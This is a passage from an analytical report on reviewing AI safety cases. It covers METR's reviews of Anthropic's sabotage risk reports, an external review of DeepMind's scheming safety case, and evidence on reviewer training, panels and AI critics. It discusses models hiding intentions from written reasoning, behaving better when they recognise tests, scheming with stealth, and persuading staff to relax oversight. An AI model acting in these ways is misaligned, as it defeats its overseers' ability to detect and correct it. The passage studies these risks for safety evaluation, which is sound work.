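Proponents of only two methods had collected any data from users. In one study, 31 master's students rated how well short arguments supported their conclusions, on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same conclusion twice, the ratings typically differed by 0.6 to one point, so even a single reader's verdict may change noticeably on a second reading. In the other study, 21 safety experts watched a presentation and answered a survey. Thirteen agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments and eight were neutral, but the survey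 measured only their opinions of the method, not how well it works.

In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed writing safety arguments partly or wholly in formal notation, and found that none offered substantial evidence of a benefit. He also noted that none of the seven types of fallacy Greenwell and colleagues had found was strictly a fault of logical form, so a program that checks proofs would not reliably catch them. In his example, a program accepts the argument that banks are next to rivers, the Desert Bank is a bank, and therefore the Desert Bank is next to a river, although a human reader sees immediately that "bank" has changed its meaning.

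The evidence for safety cases as a whole is not much better. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) reports that the main study of whether safety cases work relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. Better evidence is hard to get because a controlled trial would require a company to do the same expensive safety work twice, and few safety cases are public. The researchers don't conclude that safety cases are useless, and writing one may help engineers understand their own system, a benefit that a review of the finished document wouldn't detect. But they mention that others have reported a lack of skills and training, including an imbalance in skill between the people who develop safety cases and the people who assess them. The older industries don't seem to have a proven course for reviewers that AI companies could borrow.

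### METR's three reviews of Anthropic

METR has published reviews of three Anthropic risk reports. The first two reports covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The third covered the danger that a model might automate research and development.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
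| Danger | Sabotage | Sabotage | Automated research and development |
| Did METR agree that the risk was low? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the report's evidence support this? | Yes, with some reservations | Partly: several subclaims were weak | No |

For the first review, METR saw the full report, an internal critique of it and other unpublished documents. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one about the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down but still have them. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that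 the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

No reader, however well trained, could have discovered that from the report alone. METR had to know that the assumption mattered and be able to ask Anthropic about it. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had spoken to only one by the time it published.

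METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, using "critical" only for those likely to change the main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and six significant objections. The published version had nine minor objections, three significant ones and no critical ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original objections, although METR had also added some new ones.

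One of METR's minor objections was to a reason that resembles the irrelevant ones in the aircraft separation case. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex plans, partly on the grounds that people could easily trick the model into ignoring its instructions. METR replied that this was barely any evidence, since a model may be easy to trick and still be very capable.

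In March 2026, METR's main concern was that Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour might not be sensitive enough. Claude Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

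That last piece of evidence is similar to the Nimrod's 30 years of successful flight. An uneventful record is some evidence of safety, but it provides little evidence about rare disasters. A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each week would still have about a 95% chance of causing none in five weeks. Unlike the people responsible for the Nimrod, METR stated openly how much it relied on the record, so readers can discount its conclusion accordingly.

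In the May 2026 review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument for it. Some of its objections were much harder to find than others. Anyone with the survey responses could have noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and a reviewer with good statistical training would probably also have objected to the small sample. But METR also drew on its own earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also noticed that the argument omitted the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate AI research well before it could automate the work completely, which could add to the danger. Finding that omission took knowledge of the subject that a list of fallacies would not have supplied.

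The review also shows why it helps to judge an argument separately from its conclusion. Someone who asked only whether the risk was very low could have agreed that it was, based on METR's other evidence, and approved an inadequate report. Anthropic might then have used the same kind of survey for a later, more dangerous model.

METR reached the same overall verdict as Anthropic all three times. It may well have been right each time, but we can't tell from these reviews whether it would reject a false conclusion. It did its first review under a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic read the text before publication, though Anthropic changed nothing. For both 2026 reports, METR published its review of the original version as well as an updated one, so readers can see what the report looked like before Anthropic responded to criticism.

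### The review of DeepMind's safety case

The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had far less access and used a more elaborate method. The case concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way. It reasoned that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and how people are using and overseeing it. DeepMind used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

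The six reviewers, who spent about four person-months on the work, followed a method called Assurance 2.0. Its inventors, Bloomfield and Rushby, recommend in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) searching for defeaters systematically and recording the results, as engineers already do with hazards. They also recommend writing a counter-case, which is an argument for the opposite conclusion. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that such reviewers usually get involved late and only occasionally. Robin Bloomfield also co-wrote the DeepMind review, so it is not an independent test of his method.

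Before the structured work began, each member of the team read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the combined list contained many of the concerns that the team later developed, and the readers could already see that the case was incomplete. Those with more experience in AI, AI testing and safety engineering noticed more. The readers had some preparation, since the team had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before. The paper doesn't report how many doubts each person listed, so there is no way to tell how much one reader alone would have found.

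The structured steps mostly turned suspicions into objections specific enough for DeepMind to answer. The team found that nine of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness required the model to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. The other two tested one further ability each, so there were about three different tests. Of the five stealth tests, only two gave DeepMind's claim meaningful support. The team also read DeepMind's sources and found that one of the papers cited to show that severe harm requires situational awareness also described ways for AI systems to go wrong without it.

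The reviewers also imagined routes to disaster and compared them with DeepMind's. In one, a researcher sets up a test environment and accidentally gives an AI agent powerful credentials and unrestricted internet access. The agent might then do great damage without either of the two abilities.

When the team returned to its first list at the end, it found four significant points that six weeks of structured analysis had not developed. One was that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part. Another was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. In one step of the analysis, the team rated how strongly each test result confirmed each claim. This made the team examine the evidence from several angles but produced nothing of direct use.

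### Do software accidents refute the claim about oversight?

DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that people who work under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The team looked for historical exceptions and found two that it considered especially clear, neither of which required anyone to deceive their supervisors. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and may have cost the British economy up to £2.3 billion. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

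The second example is weaker than the team suggests. DeepMind had not set a threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was worried about deliberate sabotage. DeepMind could reply that it only meant people can't cause severe harm *on purpose* without exceptional stealth.

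The CrowdStrike outage is still a counterexample to the premise as DeepMind wrote it. It also casts some doubt on the narrower version, because a malicious change might get through the same checks that failed to stop an accidental one. A reviewer can make this sort of objection without confidential information, and a decision-maker can check it in a few minutes.

### From a defeater to a revised conclusion

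The team's published list has 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already identified. One of the new ones shows how a single doubt can change an entire argument.

1. *Claim:* A misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. DeepMind therefore has to show only that the model lacks one of them.
2. *Defeater:* A stealthy model with no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, because its prompt might supply the information it needs. For instance, an engineer might paste in a description of the company's monitoring system.
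3. *Effect on the argument:* Showing that the model lacks situational awareness is no longer enough. A similar defeater applies to stealth, since a model that is bad at hiding might persuade employees to relax their oversight.
4. *Repair:* The team recommends that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities, instead of at least one.

The repair changes one word, from "or" to "and", but it makes the conclusion much harder to support. Suppose the tests leave a 5% chance that the model has enough stealth and an independent 5% chance that it has enough situational awareness. DeepMind's original argument fails only if the model has both, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The repaired argument fails if the model has either, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 9.8%, 39 times as high.

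The reviewers did not think the tests justified even this much confidence. They judged that the results gave only weak support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither stealth nor situational awareness in real use, and moderate support to the narrower claim that it did not reliably show either ability in the tests. DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Given the defeater and this assessment of the tests, the evidence supports something closer to the narrower claim.

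A defeater is also a claim, so it can be wrong. DeepMind could answer this one by showing that prompts in the planned deployment never contain such information. The two sides had little chance to discuss such points, because DeepMind was involved only twice, when it clarified its main claim before the review and when it could comment on a draft near the end.

There are also reasons to think the review was harsh. The team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This is a good way to counter the optimism of a safety case's authors, but it also shifts response bias towards rejection, and there was no sound safety case for comparison. The reviewers also applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to make one or had only published it as research.

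### How many flaws did reviewers miss?

Reviews list only the flaws that someone found, so nobody knows how many were missed. Later discoveries give only a minimum. The earlier safety cases at BlackBerry QNX missed at least twenty problems, and the Nimrod's reviewers missed or ignored at least one fatal flaw.

When two people have read the same document independently, their overlap allows a rough estimate. Biologists use the same idea to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, reviewer B found 26 fallacies, and reviewer A had also found eight of them, or 31%. If A found 31% of all the fallacies, and not just of the ones B noticed, the total would be

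27 × 26 ÷ 8 ≈ 88

The two reviewers found 45 fallacies between them, so they would have missed almost half. Without the type of fallacy that reviewer A stopped marking, the estimated total is about 60, of which they found 29.

Neither figure is precise. The calculation assumes that all fallacies are equally easy to find, but both reviewers will tend to catch the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, so the true total could be higher. It could also be lower, because some of the differences may reflect disagreement about what counts as a fallacy. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither man could have recognised, such as a false statement about how aircraft behave.

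Nobody can make even this rough estimate for the AI reviews. METR publishes a single joint assessment. Two people on the DeepMind team checked the logic, but each took a different branch of the argument before they criticised each other's work. They covered more ground this way, but left no record of what two people would have found separately in the same pages.

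## Do selection, feedback, teamwork and tools help more than training?

One reader found 27 fallacies in three public safety cases, and a second reader of the same cases brought the total to 45. That is an increase of two-thirds, whereas the *BMJ*'s training raised the average reviewer's count by about a fifth. An organisation with a fixed budget might therefore do better to hire more reviewers, choose them differently, tell them sooner when they are wrong, or give them better tools. Researchers have tested most of these options, but seldom on safety arguments or in direct comparison with training.

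### Choosing reviewers by their qualifications

Most organisations pick reviewers by their credentials. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) tested how well this works at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the journal that also ran the trials of feedback and mentoring. The study compared what 306 experienced reviewers reported about their training and careers with the scores that 32 editors had given to 2,856 of their reviews over four years.

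Academic rank, formal training in critical appraisal or statistics, and having led a funded research project did not predict better reviews. People who worked in university-run hospitals did somewhat better, as did those less than ten years out of training. Members of research ethics committees did slightly worse, which is hard to explain. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and together the answers gave 0.52 for distinguishing acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones and 0.53 for distinguishing excellent from satisfactory.

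Qualifications might matter more among less carefully selected reviewers. The journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly got poor scores, and only 7% of the reviews in the study were unsatisfactory. Editors' scores are also a doubtful measure of whether a reviewer finds errors. But earlier studies suggest that qualifications matter little. Callaham and Tercier describe an analysis of *BMJ* reviewers in which the only useful predictors of quality were youth and training in epidemiology or statistics, and these explained just 2% of the variation. In a 1983 study at another journal, the highest-status reviewers wrote good reviews least often and most often declined to review.

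Callaham and Tercier conclude that journals should score every review, since they can't tell in advance who will be good.

### Choosing them by their results

Forecasting provides better evidence that past performance is worth measuring. The US intelligence agency that funded the detective game also ran a tournament in which research teams competed to predict world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project, which tested training, teamwork and selection on the same questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

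Forecasters gave each event a probability, and the researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02, if it occurs and 1.62 if it doesn't.

The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. Some forecasters worked alone, and others joined online teams where they shared news and criticised one another's reasoning. After the first year, the researchers named the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, superforecasters and put them into five elite teams. The table gives average second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month.

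| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period, training alone improved the score by 0.03 and teamwork alone by 0.07. Trained teams scored 0.11 better than untrained individuals, and superforecasters scored 0.09 better than trained teams.

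Greater caution doesn't explain these gains, because training and teamwork both improved resolution in both years. Resolution is the component of the Brier score that measures how well a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't, so it is the closest measure in forecasting to d′.

The figure for selection is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of talent, good colleagues and effort. The researchers assigned training and teamwork at random, but they put every selected top performer into an elite team, so there was no comparison group of top performers in regular teams. These superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams.

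Luck seems to have played a fairly small part in the superforecasters' success. People picked for one good year usually do worse in the next, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the superforecasters didn't, two years in a row. The benefit of working in elite teams could have hidden some decline. However, *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015), which analyzed 743 forecasters, also found that forecasting skill was consistent over time. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted that skill. In the Finnish study of fallacies, open-minded thinking was also one of the best predictors of who would spot them.

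Reviewers of safety cases could build up a similar record by reading documents with seeded errors, but they would need more than one document. Suppose 100 equally good reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding each of nine errors. About ten of them will find five or more by luck alone, and an organisation that hired those ten would gain nothing. With 45 errors spread over five documents, the standard deviation due to luck in the share of errors found falls from 15 percentage points to 7. The forecasters answered an average of 65 questions in the second year, so their scores were much less noisy than a single test would be.

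A selection test can also measure the wrong thing. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* analyses a test in which applicants to MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Mentors put 47% of the applicants with the top grade on their ranked lists, compared with 12% of those with the lowest grade. The AUC was 0.63, higher than the 0.52 for reviewers' qualifications, but it measures how well the test predicted which applicants mentors wanted, not how good their research turned out to be. The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as well on average as the top group, so anyone who tests reviewers with seeded errors will need to watch them take the test.

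### When does experience make people better?

Superforecasters had a great advantage over safety reviewers because they usually learned within months whether they had been right. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when this kind of experience produces real skill. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, since Kahneman was known for exposing errors in intuitive judgement and Klein for studying experts whose intuition worked.

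They settled on these conditions:

- *Valid cues:* there are stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next.
- *Practice:* the person has a long time to learn those links.
- *Feedback:* the person finds out quickly and unambiguously whether each judgement was right.

Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet all three conditions. Some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests come back positive, because sick babies show early signs and the nurses soon learn which babies had an infection. Stock pickers do not meet the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share price would already have changed it.

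Safety reviewers clearly fail on the third. Suppose a reviewer accepts 20 safety cases a year, 8% of them are flawed, and one in 20 of those flawed cases leads to a visible accident. The reviewer will wrongly accept 1.6 cases a year but learn of such a mistake only about once in 12 years. The other mistakes will look like successes. Wrong rejections may never come to light, because nobody sees how an unreleased system would have performed in use.

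Feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, which infected them and made his hunches seem right. Similarly, a review board that demands extra safeguards for every system may conclude, when no disaster follows, that all the safeguards were necessary.

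Some parts of a reviewer's job, however, offer good feedback. A reviewer who suspects that a figure doesn't match the test logs can ask for the logs and find out the same day. METR asked for details and learned that one of Anthropic's assumptions about training was doubtful. But a reviewer may never find out whether forty failed tests justify the word "cannot". Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" when people are skilled at some parts of their job but not others. Their example is auditors, who may be skilled with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at recognising signs of fraud. People find it difficult to tell where their own skill ends, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

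Practice on planted errors could provide some of the missing feedback, but these errors may contain cues that real ones lack. Reviewers who practised on them for years might become expert at finding planted errors but get little better at finding real ones.

### Three trained reviewers or four untrained ones?

If each reviewer has a chance p of finding an error and reviewers' successes are independent, the chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is

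1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the *BMJ* trial's third paper, untrained reviewers found about 30% of the major errors and trained reviewers about 36%. At those rates, three trained reviewers would together find 1 − 0.64³, or 74%, while four untrained ones would find 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Adding a fourth reviewer would therefore find slightly more of the errors than training the other three.

Assuming that reviewers miss errors independently is optimistic. Perhaps half the errors are ones that nobody on the panel can spot, for example because they don't know the relevant science, and each reviewer finds 60% of the rest. The average reviewer still finds 30% of all errors, so tests of individual reviewers would give the same average as if their misses were independent. But a panel would find far fewer errors, as the last column shows.

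| Reviewers | Independent, untrained (30%) | Independent, trained (36%) | Half the errors invisible (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 36% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 74% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 99% | 50% |

With shared blind spots, three reviewers find 47% of the errors, and no number of reviewers can find more than half. How much training helps a team then depends heavily on which errors it teaches people to find. Suppose training raises each person's average from 30% to 36%. If people only get better at finding errors they could already see, three trained reviewers will find 49%. If the gain comes from each person finding 12% of the errors that used to be invisible, three will find 63%.

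Replacing a reviewer can achieve even more. If one of the three can't see the flaws visible to the others but finds 60% of the flaws they can't see, the panel finds 72% of all flaws, although each member alone still finds only 30%. An organisation that ranked candidates by individual score would have no reason to prefer this panel.

More reviewers also raise more false alarms. Suppose three reviewers err independently, and each rejects 60% of flawed arguments and 20% of sound ones, as the untrained reviewer did in the first worked example. The result depends on how the organisation combines their verdicts.

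| Rule | Flawed arguments rejected | Sound arguments rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Reject if any of three objects | 94% | 49% | 1.6 |
| Reject if at least two object | 65% | 10% | 1.6 |
| Average three ratings of doubt | 85% | 20% | 1.9 |

If any reviewer can veto an argument, the group catches nearly every flawed one but also blocks half the sound ones. Averaging ratings works best here because reviewers' individual errors partly cancel out, and d′ grows with the square root of the number of reviewers. The threshold in the last row keeps false alarms at 20%. Averaging the ratings of about six such reviewers would reach the d′ of 2.7 that the regulator in the earlier example needed. No training course has been shown to come close to that.

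This gain also depends on the reviewers' quirks being independent. If they have a correlation of one-half, averaging three ratings gives a d′ of only 1.3, and adding more reviewers can't raise it past about 1.5. Averaging can also hide a decisive objection. If one reviewer finds that the testers counted refusals as failures, two favourable ratings shouldn't override that finding. A panel would do better to check each specific objection first and average only the doubts that remain.

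### Does discussion help reviewers agree?

Reviewers who talk to each other give up some independence, but they can correct one another's mistakes, and the forecasting teams gained from discussion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested discussion among people more like those who review AI safety cases. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 short research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each one. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

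The study measured how often one researcher's choice between two proposals matched the choices of the two researchers in the other pair. Agreement rose from 53% before discussion, little better than chance, to 68% after it. But the second figure includes only judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Discussion looks less helpful when its effect is separated from the effect of selecting confident judgements.

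| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Across all the judgements, agreement fell slightly. It rose only among the strongly confident ones, by nine points, but these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Discussion may still have added something, because agreement did not improve when Baig and colleagues averaged partners' original scores instead of using the revised ones.

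Their analysis of 129 disagreements suggests that discussion can resolve only some of them. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about earlier work. A colleague can quickly correct these mistakes. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Two reviewers of a safety case who disagree about what future models will do are unlikely to settle it in a meeting.

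The researchers also had only about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it, so longer discussion might work better.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. They then asked AI models to choose between the proposals in each pair. The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The others did no better than chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

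### Why agreement is not correctness

Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the 77% measures agreement and not accuracy. The difference can be enormous. Suppose two researchers choose between two proposals, and each has an 80% chance of picking the better one. If they err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

Two researchers who each have a 20% chance of being right agree 68% of the time, as often as two who each have an 80% chance. Agreement alone therefore can't distinguish shared expertise from a shared mistake, such as a fashionable but false belief about which techniques work. Selecting the judgements that people feel sure of doesn't solve the problem, because confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy.

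This also makes the low scores of AI models ambiguous, because the models may judge research badly or just differently from ten particular people. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoided the ambiguity by scoring results instead of opinions. Models and 24 human experts designed a series of experiments on open-ended problems in AI research, saw the results and tried again. The best model, Opus 5.5, exceeded the expert baseline, using experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The task was different, since the models could learn from results and didn't judge anyone else's proposal. Still, a model can clearly show good research judgement on one test while its agreement with human judges on another is mediocre.

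An organisation that rewards reviewers for agreeing could therefore make them worse. Reviewers would learn to predict what their colleagues will say, and a reviewer who noticed a flaw everyone else missed would get the lowest score.

### Specialist reviewers and checklists

If a panel misses flaws mainly because its members share blind spots, adding someone with different knowledge should help more than adding another generalist. Evidence from medical journals is mixed.

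*Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types* (Rethlefsen, Schroter and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 400 manuscripts submitted to three journals, including the *BMJ*. The manuscripts were all reviews of existing research, so their conclusions depended on a thorough search of the literature. The journals invited a librarian or information specialist as an extra reviewer for half of the manuscripts, chosen at random.

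The extra invitation made no clear difference to the revised papers. The share of adequately reported searches was 4.4 percentage points higher in the specialist group (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 10.7), and the risk of bias in the searches hardly changed. But journals rejected 98 manuscripts in the specialist group and 70 in the other, a difference in rejection rates of 13.8 percentage points (3.9 to 23.8).

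The specialists may have found fatal flaws that the usual reviewers missed, in which case the extra rejections were the main benefit. Or editors may have rejected more papers simply because they had one more critical report. Nobody checked whether the rejected papers deserved rejection, which was also true of the *BMJ*'s trial of training. It would have been useful to compare the specialists with an equal number of extra generalists.

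Adding statisticians as reviewers has worked better. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (2007), Cobo and colleagues randomly assigned papers at a Spanish medical journal to have an additional statistical reviewer, a reporting checklist suggested to the reviewers, both or neither. Adding a statistician clearly improved the rated quality of the final papers, but suggesting the checklist had no clear effect. In a later trial by the same group, extra reviews based on reporting guidelines seemed to help, but less than the researchers had hoped.

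Checklists remind a reviewer to check whether a paper reports how many participants dropped out, but not whether the explanation is believable. The page about 40 practice intrusions would pass a checklist that required the number of trials, the success rate and the treatment of refusals, because it includes all three.

Tools may still make reviewers more consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies that compared human judgement with simple formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage came from always giving the same result for the same evidence. A formula for safety cases can't be built yet because it would need many similar cases with known outcomes. A form with the same questions for every reviewer would provide a little of that consistency.

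### Devil's advocates and premortems

A group that has nearly made up its mind tends to stop voicing doubts. One traditional remedy is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the plan. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than expert advice alone.

Assigned devil's advocates may be less effective than genuine dissenters. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that included a genuine dissenter with groups that had an assigned devil's advocate. The genuine dissenters prompted more and better ideas. Colleagues can discount a devil's advocate's objections because they know the role requires them. However, the experiment measured the ideas people produced, not whether they could tell a flawed argument from a sound one.

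An assigned role can still bring out real dissent, as it did when BlackBerry QNX told its engineers to argue that their own system was unsafe. In a premortem, a similar method invented by Klein, team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. Each then reads out a reason, starting with the leader. The method is based on earlier research suggesting that people think of more criticisms when told that a failure is certain than when asked whether it might happen.

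In a premortem, a board considering the invented AI model would begin with the statement "A year after release, someone used the model to break into an electricity supplier's network." One member might write that the attacker found a wording the model didn't refuse, which should prompt somebody to check how the testers had treated refusals. Premortems take almost no effort, but Kahneman and Klein offer no trial showing that the additional criticisms are correct, and people can imagine a disaster for a safe system just as easily as for a dangerous one.

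### AI critics

An AI critic lists possible errors in a document for a person to check. It can cover every page of a long safety case, including the appendix, without fatigue. In the small experiment on fallacies, hints from a chatbot raised people's d′ from 0.7 to 1.9. This is a much bigger improvement than training usually produces, although the two groups were not randomly assigned.

In a larger OpenAI project, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise computer code, partly on bugs that people had inserted on purpose. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The researchers warn that an imaginary bug can mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Today's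 models are far more capable, so the error rates are out of date, but missed bugs and imaginary bugs still need to be measured separately.

Suppose a safety case has ten flaws and a reviewer working alone would find three. An AI critic lists eight of them, along with 24 unfounded objections. The reviewer checks all 32 and upholds 80% of the correct objections and 20% of the unfounded ones. The final list contains 6.4 real flaws on average, more than twice as many as the reviewer would find alone, but also 4.8 false ones. If the reviewer gets tired and starts accepting or dismissing objections without checking them, much of the benefit disappears.

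Code is also easier to check than most safety arguments. A programmer can often run the program to see whether a reported bug is real. But when an AI critic objects that a test may not reflect how a model behaves in public use, the reviewer has to judge another argument, and the critic may be more persuasive than whoever wrote the original one.

AI critics also have odd weaknesses. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two research proposals, some models changed the probability they gave to a proposal by as much as 25 percentage points. Running the comparison in both orders reveals this fault, but shared blind spots are harder to deal with. Ten copies of one model will probably miss many of the same errors, as in the last column of the panel table. If the developer used that model to help write the safety case, those may be the errors that remain in it.

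Reviewers may also become less careful once an automated critic has checked the safety case. Kahneman and Klein point to evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Reviewers are better protected against this if they read the safety case and write down any doubts before opening the critic's list. The organisation then also has a record of what they found without help.

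## How should the people who decide on AI deployment be chosen, trained and organised?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly judge their own safety arguments. Some employees draft an argument, others criticise it, and senior executives decide whether it is good enough. Outside reviewers have gained much better access since September 2026, but they can only advise and publish.

### Who decides now

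Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary policy under which the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Company experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors. The board and the Trust must approve a report only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway.

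Anthropic must get an outside review only if two conditions hold. The first is that the model can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has roughly doubled the speed of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this condition as a very high bar. The second is that the public version of the report leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusion.

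The Trust can also ask for an outside review, a power Anthropic (2026) gave it in April. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Trust had not asked for one for the 186-page August report. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so by default they start work after the executives have decided. Anthropic may later require them to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

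Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. These rules may change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting them after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability. Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. None of the three companies' policies lets an outside reviewer stop a release.

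The law adds little outside judgement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. It does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. But this commitment covers tests of the model, and an evaluator can run a test competently without judging whether the company's conclusion follows from the results.

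Companies have recently begun to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR, in October. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

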